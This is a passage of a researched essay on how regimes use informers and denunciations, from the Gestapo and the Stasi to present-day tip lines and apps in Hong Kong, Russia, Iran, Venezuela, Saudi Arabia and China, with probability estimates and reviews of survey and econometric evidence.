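Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist, makes a similar argument about armed groups in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), which draws on his research on violence in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, in the 1940s. An army that wants to punish only the enemy's helpers needs local people to identify them. Local people often name their own rivals, so a killing that looks political may have begun with a dispute over land or a broken engagement. Kalyvas argues that the army and civilians produce the violence together, because the army uses force against people whom civilians name. The army can make some mistakes and still deter people, provided they believe that it generally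 finds the guilty. If it kills people regardless of what they have done, it may drive them to the other side for protection.

Most people in a dictatorship at peace have no other side to join, which suggests that a secure regime can survive more mistakes than an army fighting for control of a village. The Soviet regime survived mass operations that went far beyond what deterrence required, since the police arrested people for their origins or their past, which they could not change by obeying. But in November 1938 the leadership halted the operations and blamed the NKVD for careless investigations and unfounded arrests, so even Stalin's government did not disregard accuracy indefinitely.

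A regime can also tolerate false reports without wanting them. Heydrich's threat to send malicious denouncers to a camp is evidence that the Nazi leadership wanted fewer false reports. Gellately found that it still preferred too many tips to too few, which makes sense as a choice between two kinds of error. In the invented town, checking every report is worthwhile if catching one underground member justifies 26 investigations. A police force that fears conspiracies will readily accept that trade-off, particularly since most of the harm from a wrong accusation falls on the accused.

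## How did informers affect people who were never reported?

Most Germans never attracted the interest of a Gestapo officer or a Stasi informer, but they knew that somebody might report them. As Dörner argued, even a small minority of denouncers can keep everybody on edge, because a man who wants to tell a joke does not know which of his listeners would pass it on. This uncertainty lets a few informers silence many people they never meet.

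Informers deter the wider population only if people know that informers exist but not who they are. People aren't deterred by an informer they don't suspect, and an informer everybody knows about silences only the people near him. The Stasi sometimes added to the uncertainty on purpose. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) quotes the historian Mary Fulbrook, who writes that the Stasi liked to spread distorted stories with just enough truth in them to make people suspicious of somebody.

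### An informer in a group of ten

Suppose that a share *q* of the population are informers and that people mix at random. Each person has a chance of 1 − *q* of not being an informer, so the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Density of informers | Chance of at least one in a group of 10 | Chance of at least one among 100 acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Gestapo in northern Bavaria, 1943–44 (1 in 30,000) | 0.03% | 0.3% |
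| Stasi, county with the fewest (0.12%) | 1.2% | 11% |
| Stasi, average county (0.38%) | 3.7% | 32% |
| Stasi, Kowalczuk's total (1 in 150) | 6.5% | 49% |
| Stasi, county with the most (1.03%) | 9.8% | 64% |
| Stasi, Müller-Enbergs's total (1 in 87) | 11% | 69% |

The county figures come from Lichter and colleagues and cover only informers who actively spied for the Stasi's local offices in the 1980s.

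A random group of ten East Germans usually contained no informer. About one person in 15 would have had to inform for most such groups to contain one. But people belonged to several groups, and by Kowalczuk's total, someone with a hundred acquaintances had an even chance of knowing an informer.

Larger groups were more likely to include an informer. At Kowalczuk's density, the chance is 2 per cent in a group of three and 18 per cent in a group of thirty. This fits the historian Richard Popplewell's remark, quoted by Lichter and colleagues, that the Stasi's presence prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest groups".

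Real groups, though, are not random samples. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 informers spread evenly, a group of ten has a 10 per cent chance of including one. If the police place five of those informers in opposition circles with 50 members in all, the chance rises to 65 per cent for a group of ten from these circles and falls to 9 per cent for a group from the rest of the town. The police can therefore make opposition much riskier without recruiting anyone new. If other townspeople hear that an opposition circle contained informers, they may overestimate the number in their own circles.

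The risk from any one remark was still low. By Kowalczuk's total, a remark to ten random East Germans had a 6.5 per cent chance of reaching an informer. If every informer reported such remarks and 5 per cent of reports had consequences, as Müller-Enbergs estimated, the speaker had about one chance in 300 of suffering for it. The true risk was higher because other listeners could also report the speaker. Even so, it was probably too low to silence people unless they feared severe consequences or overestimated the danger. They had reason to fear the consequences, since someone who was reported could lose a promotion or a university place, and they had reason to overestimate the danger because they did not know how many informers there were. According to Lichter and colleagues, relatives of people who criticised the regime regularly got into trouble too.

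Recruited informers can explain very little of this caution in Nazi Germany, because a group of ten people had about one chance in 3,000 of including one. Germans had to worry instead about denouncers, whose number nobody could know in advance.

### How Germans remembered the Gestapo

In the 1990s Eric Johnson and Karl-Heinz Reuband surveyed elderly Germans about their lives under Nazism and published the results in *What We Knew* (2005). They surveyed four thousand Jews and non-Jews, according to the publisher's description. According to Evans, only a small minority had ever feared arrest by the Gestapo, and a majority admitted they had been positive or mainly positive about Nazism at some time.

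Jewish and non-Jewish respondents remembered Nazi Germany very differently. To Elise and Hermann Gottfried, a Jewish couple, all Germans had seemed like "detectives in civilian clothing". Hubert Lutz, who was not Jewish and had spent ten years in the Hitler Youth, said he had never heard anybody suggest spying on parents or on anyone else. The publisher chose these two interviews for their contrast, so they don't show how typical either view was. But the difference makes sense, because a non-Jewish German could mostly stay out of trouble by watching what he said, whereas Jews were in danger however careful they were.

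For non-Jews, having little fear was also fairly realistic. In his earlier book *Nazi Terror*, Johnson estimated that the Gestapo investigated only about 1 per cent of non-Jews between 1933 and 1945, and that many of those prosecuted belonged to groups it targeted. According to Washington Examiner's *Germany and the Jews*, he concluded that "very few" ordinary Germans had feared arrest.

The survey has weaknesses as a measure of fear. *Up in smoke goes the lie that the Holocaust was a big secret*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, reports that two-thirds of the sample were teenagers when the war began. Johnson and Reuband disagree about how much this matters. Reuband estimates that a third of Germans knew about the mass murder of the Jews, but Johnson estimates half, because older respondents had known more than younger ones. Age could also have affected the answers about fear.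 Few people who had been active in the communist or Social Democratic parties before 1933 can have lived long enough to take part, and the regime had killed some of them.

Johnson and Reuband might also have received different answers in different towns, since Protestants generally supported the Nazis more than Catholics did. A reviewer in Australian Book Review objects that they drew their respondents in Germany from only four places and seem to have picked two of them, Krefeld and Cologne, for convenience. The reviewer also complains that the book gives little information about the respondents or the towns.

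The effect of memory on the results is harder to judge. People who came through the dictatorship unharmed may have forgotten how anxious they had been. But respondents could conveniently have excused doing nothing by saying they had been afraid, and most did not, which makes their answers more believable.

Even if the survey answers are accurate, they do not show that Germans spoke freely. Someone who never criticised the government outside his family had little reason to fear arrest. The drop in pub cases before the Augsburg court suggests that many people had learned to keep quiet. A survey could test deterrence better by asking what people had stopped saying, and to whom.

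### Caution in East Germany

Historians describe a good deal of everyday caution in East Germany, and Lichter and colleagues collect several of their accounts. One compares the Stasi's presence to a scratchy T-shirt, which people noticed all the time but which didn't hurt them badly. Fulbrook writes that friendships inevitably had a shadow of distance and doubt. According to Bruce, the vast majority of citizens had direct contact with the Stasi several times in their lives, so they knew from experience that it was there.

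*Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024), a study of East German inventors, makes a slightly different point, that fear of surveillance led people to rely heavily on family and close friends. The two descriptions are compatible, because people who distrust most of their acquaintances may depend more on the few they trust, even if they sometimes doubt them too.

Most of these accounts are recollections from after 1989, when people knew how large the informer network had been. They also cannot show how much of the caution was due to informers, since East Germans had other reasons to be careful, including the party, their employers and the border regime. To isolate the effect of informers, researchers need to compare places that had many of them with otherwise similar places that had few.

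### Neighbouring counties with different numbers of informers

Lichter and colleagues made such a comparison, but they could not simply compare all counties, because the Stasi did not place informers at random. If it recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, low trust could be a cause of surveillance rather than a result.

Lichter and colleagues got around this by pairing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. East Germany's central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some recruited many more informers than others. The paired counties should therefore have been much alike except for the district office in charge. To exclude local reasons for recruiting informers, the researchers also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of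 its district, and used only the predicted density in their main estimates.

They then looked at how people from these counties answered a long-running German household survey after reunification. They assigned each person to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they had since moved. The table gives the estimated effect of one standard deviation more informers, or about 14 more per 10,000 inhabitants. The average was 38 per 10,000.

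| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
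| Education | 0.28 years less |

The effect on trust is small for any one person. It would move someone from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. The effects on politics are larger.

Two of the researchers' checks help show how informers affected people whom nobody reported. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how many people the authorities had arrested in each county, so arrests do not explain the pattern. In counties with more informers, interest in politics was also already lower in the first years after reunification, and turnout was lower in the 1990 elections, before East Germans could read their files. The political effects therefore cannot be due only to people discovering later who had spied on them. The effect on trust could be, because the survey first measured trust in 2003. By then people had been able to read their files for eleven years,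 and those in counties with more informers presumably had more unpleasant discoveries to make.

### How strong is the evidence on trust?

The result for trust depends heavily on the method. Across all counties, people from places with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. In comparisons between neighbouring counties, the relationship is negative, but it is statistically significant only after Lichter and colleagues adjust for differences in population, industry and history. They suspect that the Stasi placed more informers where people were more civic-minded and the economy had more potential, which would hide the damage to trust in a simple comparison. This explanation is possible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

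District borders also made less difference to informer density than the study's design might suggest. Neighbouring counties differed by 0.149 percentage points on average if they were in different districts, compared with 0.121 if they were in the same one. The analysis included only 14 districts, so there were few independent decisions to compare. Lichter and colleagues repeated their tests with methods meant for such small numbers, and most results held up, though the one for self-employment became weaker.

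The study also cannot separate the effect of informers from that of the Stasi's other work. A zealous district office might have tapped more telephones and ruined more careers as well as recruiting more informers. The district of Magdeburg, for example, had 8 per cent of the population but 17 per cent of the tapped telephone conversations. Lichter and colleagues accept that their measure represents the Stasi's work as a whole. They think electronic surveillance would probably damage trust between friends less, but they cannot test this with their data.

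They also calculate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This estimate is much less certain than the others because it assumes that the effect continues in a straight line down to zero informers, although every county in the data had some.

The strongest reason for doubt is a second study with a similar design, *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022). It used the same household survey and much the same informer data, but found no relationship between informer density and either trust or education. Lichter and colleagues also found weak signs that people from heavily watched counties were more drawn to the far left or far right, while D'Acunto and colleagues found them more likely to hold mainstream views.

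The findings may differ partly because D'Acunto and colleagues studied only heads of households and adjusted for somewhat different county characteristics. But if such choices can make an effect on trust disappear, the effect is not well established.

D'Acunto and colleagues find lasting effects of another kind. In 2018, people from counties with more informers were more likely to say that somebody had denounced them to the Stasi. This suggests that they had noticed the difference in surveillance, though some may have learned of the denunciation only from their files. People from these counties were also less impulsive and inquisitive, more worried about immigration, and less likely to borrow money. D'Acunto and colleagues interpret these traits as conformity to the norms of the old regime. Conformity fits deterrence by uncertainty better than a loss of trust in strangers would, since people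 who guard their speech for decades might well go on avoiding attention. Some of the evidence for conformity is weak, though, because avoiding debt may be a German norm but can also just mean that someone is careful with money.

The theoretical paper *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) cites Lichter and colleagues for the claim that East Germans who lived under denser surveillance remain less engaged in civic life decades later. Lichter and colleagues found smaller effects among people born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi.

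## How do present-day autocracies collect denunciations online?

In Nazi Germany a denouncer usually had to speak to an official, who would know his name and could question him. Several present-day governments have set up apps, web forms, chatbots or messaging accounts through which the public can report others. The reports still come from volunteers, but sending one takes a minute or two and can be done in private.

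### How a digital channel changes a report

Most obviously, reporting takes less effort online. The lawyer Mikhail Gusev says in *МВД закрепляет механизм подачи онлайн-заявлений о преступлениях*, a Kommersant article on plans for online crime reports in Russia, that people often avoid the police because they don't want to go through the formalities in person. An online form removes this obstacle for both fraud victims and denouncers.

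An app can increase the number of reports without making them more accurate. If it doubled both correct and wrong reports in the hypothetical town, the police would have the names of 40 underground members instead of 20, but also about 1,000 innocent people to investigate instead of 500. The share of wrong names would rise if the effort of visiting a police station had mainly put off people with weak suspicions.

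Channels differ in how much anonymity they offer, and a denouncer hidden from his neighbours may still be known to the police. Since 23 May 2025, Russia's interior ministry has accepted electronic appeals only from people who log in with a verified state account and give a Russian email address, according to Holod's *МВД будет игнорировать отправленные с иностранной электронной почты обращения* (2025). Hong Kong's police promise not to collect personal data, although a text message or email normally shows the sender's number or address. If officers cannot identify the sender, they cannot question the accuser, which was the Gestapo's main way of testing a report.

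Photographs and screenshots partly make up for this. An officer who receives a link to a post can read it himself, whatever he thinks of the sender. For a remark made in a kitchen, he still has to rely on the witness unless somebody recorded it.

Software can also sort reports and forward them to the right office. People did this in Nazi Germany, and some complaints never got past the party branch. Another lawyer quoted by Kommersant, Vladislav Bezushkevich, expects an electronic register to make it harder for Russian police to lose a report, backdate it or avoid recording it.

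### Hong Kong's national security line

In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, with sentences of up to life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. The police's National Security Department opened a reporting line on 5 November. According to the government's notice, *National security hotline launched* (2020), people can send information, photographs, audio and video by WeChat, text message or email. Nobody answers or replies, so officers can't use the line to ask follow-up questions.

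Hong Kong's national security tip line received more than 1,000 tips within hours of opening, according to South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong national security law*. It had received 10,000 by the end of the first week, Leung reported in *Hong Kong’s controversial national security law tip line gets 10,000 messages*, though a government source told the same newspaper that some were repeats. The Hong Kong Police Force counts more than 1.1 million by the end of 2025, or about 580 a day. In April 2026 the security secretary, Chris Tang, put the total at 1.2 million, according to TVB News' *national security risks persist with 1.2mn reports received since hotline launch* (2026).

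In Hong Kong, a city of about 7.5 million people, this is roughly one tip-off a year for every 35 residents. The Gestapo's Treachery Act reports for 1937 came to one for every 3,900 Germans. The roughly hundredfold gap is not a reliable measure of how willing people in each place were to denounce, because the two figures count different things. The Hong Kong police count messages, and one person can send hundreds of them, including from outside the city. The German figure counts reports registered by an office under one law.

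The National Security Department had arrested only 385 people by the end of 2025, according to China Daily (2026). At least 28 of these arrests came before the line opened. Even if every later arrest began with a tip, that would be one arrest for about every 3,100 tip-offs. The police do not publish how many arrests began with a tip, so the line's contribution could be anywhere from almost nothing to substantial.

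Hong Kong has a separate anti-terrorism line, which had received 28,000 tips by April 2024, according to The Star's *Hong Kong anti-terrorism hotline receives 28,000 tip-offs since launch* (2024). An officer there said his unit considered whether a post was meant to incite violence and passed relevant cases to the National Security Department. People therefore still decide which tips become cases.

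### Russia's bots and serial denouncers

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it passed laws against spreading "fakes" about the army and "discrediting" it. The first digital channels for reporting such offences appeared within weeks. *Enemies of the state* (2022), an article by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, describes how A Just Russia, a party in parliament, set up a website to collect reports of deliberate harm to the state. In Kaliningrad, the regional government used the emergency alert system to text residents a link to a Telegram bot. At least seven other regions had similar bots.

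Many of the reports that journalists have traced come from organised groups. The best known is the League of the Safe Internet, founded in 2011 with support from the interior ministry and led by Ekaterina Mizulina, a senator's daughter. The public can send the League links through its website or a Telegram bot, according to Paper, a St Petersburg news outlet. Its staff review the links, and its lawyers write formal statements to the police or the Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes. The League does some of the sorting that Nazi party branches once did, though it specialises in what people publish.

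Other groups are anonymous Telegram channels. Their administrators post a target's contact details and social media links, along with a template complaint and instructions on where to send it, according to Meduza's *‘The state encourages it’*, an English version of an investigation by the Russian outlet iStories. One target was Usman Baratov, a Moscow resident who had posted a picture of a chicken with a caption mocking egg prices and the war. Bloggers and the channel Direct Action called on their followers to report him. The authorities charged him with inciting hatred, and he had spent five months in detention by the time the investigation appeared.

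Counts of these denunciations differ a great deal, even for Mizulina herself.

| Counted by | Period | What was counted | Total | Mizulina's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | January 2022 – November 2023 | Reports by serial denouncers | Not given | 3,915, with the League |
| iStories, in Meduza | February 2022 – May 2024 | Complaints visible in public posts | At least 3,500 | 148 in two years |
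| *Caution, News*, a Telegram outlet | January 2024 – April 2025 | Public denunciations by the five most active | At least 350 | 80 |

The last row comes from The New Times' *Z-activists have written at least 350 public denunciations* (2025). In a fourth count, the outlet Verstka found that Mizulina had reported at least 318 public figures, according to The New Times' *«Safe Internet League» led by Ekaterina Mizulina reported more than 300 people* (2025). The figures are compatible if the League sends most of its reports to the authorities without announcing them, and if one announced complaint can name dozens of people.

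According to Meduza, public figures filed only 7.6 per cent of the complaints iStories studied, and ordinary Russians appear to have filed most of the rest. Yet a single channel with 5,600 followers, Mrakoborets, accounted for 70 per cent of the complaints and calls to complain. The data show that a few administrators find most of the targets, but not how many people wrote to the police in response to Mrakoborets's nearly 2,500 calls.

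Some individuals also write denunciations in large numbers. A private individual calling herself Anna Korobkova told Paper that she had written 764 in the first year of the war and 783 between January and November 2023, though these totals are her own claim. She uses email to denounce experts who give interviews to media the state has labelled "foreign agents". She said she wants to deter commentators by making them wonder whether somebody will report them to their employer, and she compared her work to submarine warfare, in which few ships sink but many stay in port.

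Bergemann's volunteer model, in which people denounce rivals they know, does not fit Korobkova and the Telegram channels well, because they mostly accuse strangers they find by searching the internet. Channel members told iStories that they acted out of civic duty, and Korobkova said she feared having to pay reparations to Ukraine if the government fell. The anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova, who studies denunciation and whom Korobkova has denounced, thinks most ordinary denouncers still want to harm someone they have quarrelled with. She and Bergemann may both be right about people who write one denunciation, but belief or enjoyment of the work explains more of those who write them every day.

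### How many Russian cases begin with a report?

A study of 110 politically motivated cases in St Petersburg between March 2022 and November 2023 found evidence of a report in 18 of them, or 16 per cent. Police, prosecutors and FSB officers wrote 12 of these reports, the media regulator and the ruling party wrote two, and ordinary citizens wrote four. An officer who finds a post and writes it up is doing police work, so the share of cases with a denunciation from the public was closer to 4 per cent.

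The true share is probably higher, because the outlet relied on announcements by the courts, which do not always mention a report. But it would have to be many times higher to approach the 73 per cent that Ruckenbiel found for critics in and around Düsseldorf. The difference makes sense because people now express their opinions online, where the police can read public posts without a witness. They also have good access to VK, Russia's largest social network, which must store users' messages and hand them over on request. By February 2023, 44 per cent of the administrative cases for "discrediting" the army on social media concerned VK posts.

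Arkhipova has a database of about 6,900 cases under Russia's two main wartime speech laws, and almost 500 of them concern something a person said aloud. She assumes that all of these began with a report. If so, Russian police still depend on witnesses to learn what people say aloud, much as the Gestapo did, but such remarks now make up only about 7 per cent of the cases.

Cases that start with a citizen's report can end in long prison sentences. A pensioner complained about anti-war messages that the artist Sasha Skochilenko had put on supermarket price tags, and a court sentenced Skochilenko to seven years. Oleg Belousov, an amateur archaeologist, got five and a half years after an acquaintance reported his VK comments. Many other reports led to much less. DW's *Russians denounce opponents of Ukraine war* (2022) describes a father who reported his daughter and a man who reported a colleague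 after an argument. The police questioned the daughter and the colleague, but neither case had gone to trial by July 2022.

Well-known denouncers seem to have better results. The New Times reports that about 40 per cent of the 350 public denunciations by the five most active denouncers "succeeded", with results including at least 30 criminal cases, 40 cancelled events and 15 filmed apologies. Charter 97 says that 60 per cent of Mizulina's reports ended in "prosecution". That would be 48 of her 80 reports, more than the 30 criminal cases counted for all five denouncers, so "prosecution" presumably includes milder measures. These denouncers also have reason to choose easy targets and to publicise cases that the authorities were already pursuing. The researcher Ilya Utekhin told iStories that security agencies use many members of parliament to start investigations, because an officer can then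 refer to a "signal" from outside.

### What the Russian regulator's totals count

The largest Russian figures come from Roskomnadzor, the agency that censors the media and the internet. The Insider's *Russians wrote almost 145,000 denunciations in six months* reports that the agency received 144,835 complaints from individuals in the first half of 2022, most of them about the war. It also says that the busiest month was March, with 10,323. Six months at that rate would total only about 62,000, so the two figures cannot cover the same set of complaints.

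*Denunciation of Some Russians by Others has Tripled Over the Last Year* (Goble, 2026) summarises a *Komsomolskaya Pravda* newspaper article that gives 86,000 complaints for 2024 and 252,000 for 2025. If these figures were comparable with the earlier total, Russians would have complained much less in all of 2024 than in six months of 2022, and the "tripling" would only have brought complaints back to somewhat below their 2022 rate. The agency may instead have changed what it counts.

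Many of the complaints are not political. Someone who complains that a website has published his telephone number, for example, is not a denouncer in any useful sense. A deputy head of Roskomnadzor said that more than 145,000 complaints in 2025 and the first half of 2026 concerned personal data, according to Moskva News Agency's *Роскомнадзор получил более 145 тыс. обращений по вопросам персональных данных*. If they arrived at an even rate, about 97,000 came in 2025, which would be 38 per cent of that year's total if the total includes them.

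The reported rise in complaints also coincided with a fall in political prosecutions. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) found that the number of politically motivated criminal cases had returned to its pre-war level, although sentences had lengthened and the authorities were concealing more information. Complaints to Roskomnadzor more often concern online content, which the agency can simply block. In 2025 it restricted access to 1.289 million items, according to Radio Svoboda's *Роскомнадзор заблокировал в 2025 году на 59% контента больше, чем в 2024*. Even if each of the 252,000 complaints had led to one restriction, four-fifths of the restrictions would have started another way. The agency also has automated systems that search text, images and video.

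### Apps in Iran, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia

Iran's Nazer app is more automated than the Hong Kong line or the Russian bots. According to a March 2025 report by the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, police and approved members of the public could use the app to report a woman in a vehicle who was not wearing a headscarf, by entering the number plate, place and time. The app then alerted the police and texted the vehicle's registered owner a warning that the police could impound it. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport. The denouncer did not need to know the woman's name, and the owner might not have been in the car. The threat of impoundment gave taxi drivers a reason to watch what their passengers wore.

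Before the disputed presidential election of July 2024, Venezuelans used an app called VenApp to report power cuts and water failures. When protests broke out after the vote, Nicolás Maduro, then president, urged people to use it to report protesters. Apple and Google removed it from their stores within days, and Amnesty International criticised its use against demonstrators. The authorities detained more than 2,000 people in the weeks after the vote, but they did not say how many had been reported through the app. Officers also had informants in local party organisations and videos of the protests, so the arrests alone do not show that VenApp mattered much.

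Saudi Arabia's interior ministry has run the app Kollona Amn ("We are all security") since 2017. It mostly handles routine matters, such as traffic accidents and ordinary crime. It became known abroad in 2022, when an appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her activity on Twitter. Another user had told her online that he had reported her through the app. It is unknown whether his report led to her arrest. Courts later reduced the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

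Venezuela and Saudi Arabia each had an app that took both ordinary complaints and political ones. This helps a government because people already have the app on their phones. It also makes published totals hard to interpret, since they include reports of burst pipes as well as reports of protesters.

### Rewards for tips

China offers the largest published rewards among these governments. The Ministry of State Security opened a telephone line, 12339, in 2015 and a reporting website in 2018 for tips about spying and other threats to national security. Its June 2022 rules set four grades of payment, from up to 10,000 yuan for the lowest to more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable information. These public channels are separate from China's system of recruited informers.

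Rewards can encourage false reports like Mrs Csizmazia's in Hungary. Authorities can reduce this risk by paying only after confirming a report. Hong Kong's scheme against the misuse of public housing works this way, and it gives an idea of how many tips are confirmed. By the end of March 2026 the Housing Department had received 5,400 reports from people who gave their real names, according to The Standard's *$75,000 paid out after 5,400 public housing abuse tip-offs*.

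| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Received | 5,400 |
| Contained enough basic information to follow up | about 900 |
| Investigation finished | 600 |
| Confirmed and rewarded with HK$3,000 | 25 |

Only one report in 216 had earned a reward, although 300 investigations were still open. Conditions were close to ideal for a tip line, because the senders gave their names and officials could check whether a flat was empty by watching it for three months. Anonymous tips about national security are harder to check, so there is little reason to expect better results from them.

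Since January 2026, officials in Russia's Nizhny Novgorod region who report an attempted bribe have received a bonus of half their salary, according to Charter 97. This is an ordinary anti-corruption measure, but it gets officials used to being paid for reports. The *Komsomolskaya Pravda* journalist Dina Karpitskaya, whose article Goble summarises, found companies that write denunciations for a fee. One offered to make a target "run around police stations" and to go through his social media accounts, so a customer with a private grudge would not have to find an offence himself.

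### Do the channels increase reporting?

Governments publish how many reports a channel receives, but these counts do not show how many of the reports people would have made without it. Somebody who texts Hong Kong's police might otherwise have phoned a police station. Most of the first wartime denunciations in Russia that OVD-Info describes came from passers-by, neighbours or people who phoned the police, and OVD-Info does not link any of them to the new bots.

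Operators also benefit from large totals, because a big number suggests public support and a high risk for anyone who breaks the law. Hong Kong's authorities advertise their hotline heavily. In July 2026 the police sent five themed buses around the city on routes whose numbers together form the hotline's number, according to Sing Tao Headline's *《香港國安法》公布實施6周年 國安號巴士宣傳啟動為期一個月* (2026). Each day the first hundred people to post a photograph of one received a souvenir. In October the security secretary was still urging residents to report suspicions early, in an interview with the pro-Beijing newspaper Wen Wei Po, *鄧炳強：市民須辨別國安潛在風險 見疑及早通報* (2026). Advertising can bring in more tips. Even if nobody reads them, it also reminds people who never send one that others might report them.

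The Russian evidence suggests that official demand matters at least as much as the ease of reporting online. The bots and websites appeared in March 2022, but iStories found that denunciations rose markedly only in 2023. Utekhin argues in Meduza that their number depends directly on how intensely the authorities repress people. This resembles Dörner's account of 1933, when new laws and receptive officials prompted denunciations without any new technology. Public posts are an imperfect measure, though, because the channels may just have become more open about what they were doing.

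A planned change in Russia could provide better evidence. At present, a police officer prints out an online crime report, registers it by hand and asks the sender to come in if it calls for a criminal case. A draft order from the interior ministry would give electronic reports the same legal force as paper ones, and Gusev expects this to increase the number of reports considerably. A human rights project quoted in *Власти РФ упростят процедуру подачи доносов на критиков войны*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet UA News, warns that senders would no longer have to sign a statement that they know the penalty for false reports. If that is correct, the order would make reporting easier and also weaken a deterrent to lying, so a rise in reports could be due to either.

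The regional bots of 2022 offer a cleaner comparison, because only some regions had one. Researchers could compare how many speech cases began with a citizen's report in regions with and without a bot, before and after March 2022. They would need court files that name the source, and they would have to account for the fact that governors who set up bots may also have had more zealous police.

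## How does China combine informers with digital surveillance?

China has a public line and website for tips and has recruited millions of informers. Its police also have cameras, phone tracking and internet monitoring that the Stasi lacked. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the informers, and the party officials who direct them, matter more than the equipment. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he calls labour and organisation the "backbone" of the system. According to Olivia Cheung's review of the book in the journal Pacific Affairs, scholars had not studied the Chinese Communist Party's use of coercion systematically before. Pei's account is therefore hard to check against others, and several of his totals are based on a few local figures.

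### A small political police

China has two services that spy on its own citizens. The political security branch of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary police, does most of this spying. The Ministry of State Security mainly watches foreigners, ethnic minorities and people with contacts abroad. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) mentions an activist whose case passed from the Ministry of Public Security to the Ministry of State Security after she visited Taiwan in 2011.

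Pei estimates that the political security branch has 60,000 to 100,000 officers, assuming that it makes up 3 to 5 per cent of China's two million uniformed police. He supports this range with two local figures, both of which fall outside it. The branch had 40 officers in the city of Puyang in 1993, or 2.4 per cent of the local force, and 24 in a district of Urumqi in 2012, or 5.7 per cent. The Puyang figure is more than thirty years old, and Urumqi is the capital of Xinjiang, where the state watches the Uyghur minority unusually closely. Applied to all of China, these shares would give the branch 48,000 or 114,000 officers.

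An error of this size would not affect Pei's main point. His estimate gives one officer for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, fewer per head than the pre-war Gestapo had. The Stasi's Perleberg office, with one surveillance officer for every 3,750 residents, is a fairer comparison than the Stasi's entire staff, which Pei uses. By that measure, East Germany had four to six times as many political police per head as China. The gap would be smaller if the Chinese figure included the Ministry of State Security.

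A branch this small needs others to do routine work. In 1991 the branch in Panshi, a city in north-eastern China, assigned political security to particular officers in every police station and required all station officers to train for it. Universities, state-owned firms and neighbourhood committees also watch people, and party bodies called political-legal committees coordinate the work at every level of government. Pei calls this "distributed surveillance". He thinks it saves money and protects the party leadership, because no single agency controls enough information and agents to turn against it.

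### How Pei arrives at his total

The most numerous informers are the *xinxiyuan*, or "information personnel". No national figure for them is public, so Pei looked for local ones. Most of China's nearly 3,000 counties and districts publish yearbooks that summarise the local authorities' accomplishments, sometimes including how many informers they have. In *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"* (Behuniak, 2024), Pei says he found many of these yearbooks, along with local police histories, in a Hong Kong library.

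He concluded from the local reports that *xinxiyuan* probably make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population. In a population of 1.4 billion, that is 9.8 to 15.4 million people. WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) uses the figure "up to 16 million", which rounds the higher number up slightly. Informers recruited by the police would be additional.

The range is almost the same as East Germany's, which runs from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent across Kowalczuk's and Müller-Enbergs's counts. But many *xinxiyuan* have lighter duties than Stasi informers had, so they may be more like the "societal collaborators" whom Kowalczuk left out of his count.

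Pei's total is best treated as an order of magnitude. Officials who have recruited many informers have more reason to print the number, so the places with figures may not be typical. Officials also write the yearbooks to show what they have achieved, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate. The volumes cover different periods, too. Pei's source list, *Yearbooks and Local Gazettes Referenced in Guarding Dictatorship*, includes a yearbook for 1996 and another for 2019. Local figures can also be ambiguous. In 2005, police in one district of the city of Daqing recruited 225 secret agents and 573 "information liaison personnel", but these figures do not show how many informers the district had altogether or how many had dropped out.

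A national estimate of informers based on only a few counties could vary widely depending on which counties are used. The police chief of Kailu, a county in Inner Mongolia, told the state news agency Xinhua that his officers had recruited 12,093 informers among 400,000 inhabitants, according to China Digital Times' *Chinese Police Chief Boasts of Recruiting One in 33 Residents as Informants*. The Telegraph, quoted in the same article, calculated that this rate would give China as a whole at least 39 million informers, more than twice Pei's upper estimate. Kailu does not refute Pei's estimate, because the chief may have been exaggerating and Pei's total excludes informers recruited by the police.

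### What the informers report

Pei described three kinds of informer to Rachel Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*.

| Kind | Who recruits them | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| *Xinxiyuan* (information personnel) | Apparently local party bodies | Report on the public mood, and sometimes on a particular neighbour, student or colleague |
| *Teqing* (special intelligence personnel) | Police | Infiltrate suspect groups, watch public places, pass on what they hear |
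| *Ermu* (ears and eyes) | Neighbourhood police officers | Much the same, often about ordinary crime |

He knows little about the second and third kinds because the police classify the details. According to one police history from Shaanxi province, about 10 per cent of these informers infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watched places such as railway stations and shopping malls, and the other half told their handlers whatever they heard.

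Pei thinks people become informers for a mixture of reasons. Students can earn party membership or a place at a good graduate school. A taxi driver whose licence comes up for renewal every year may find it hard to refuse a police officer. Pei uses the driver as an illustration and does not cite a particular case.

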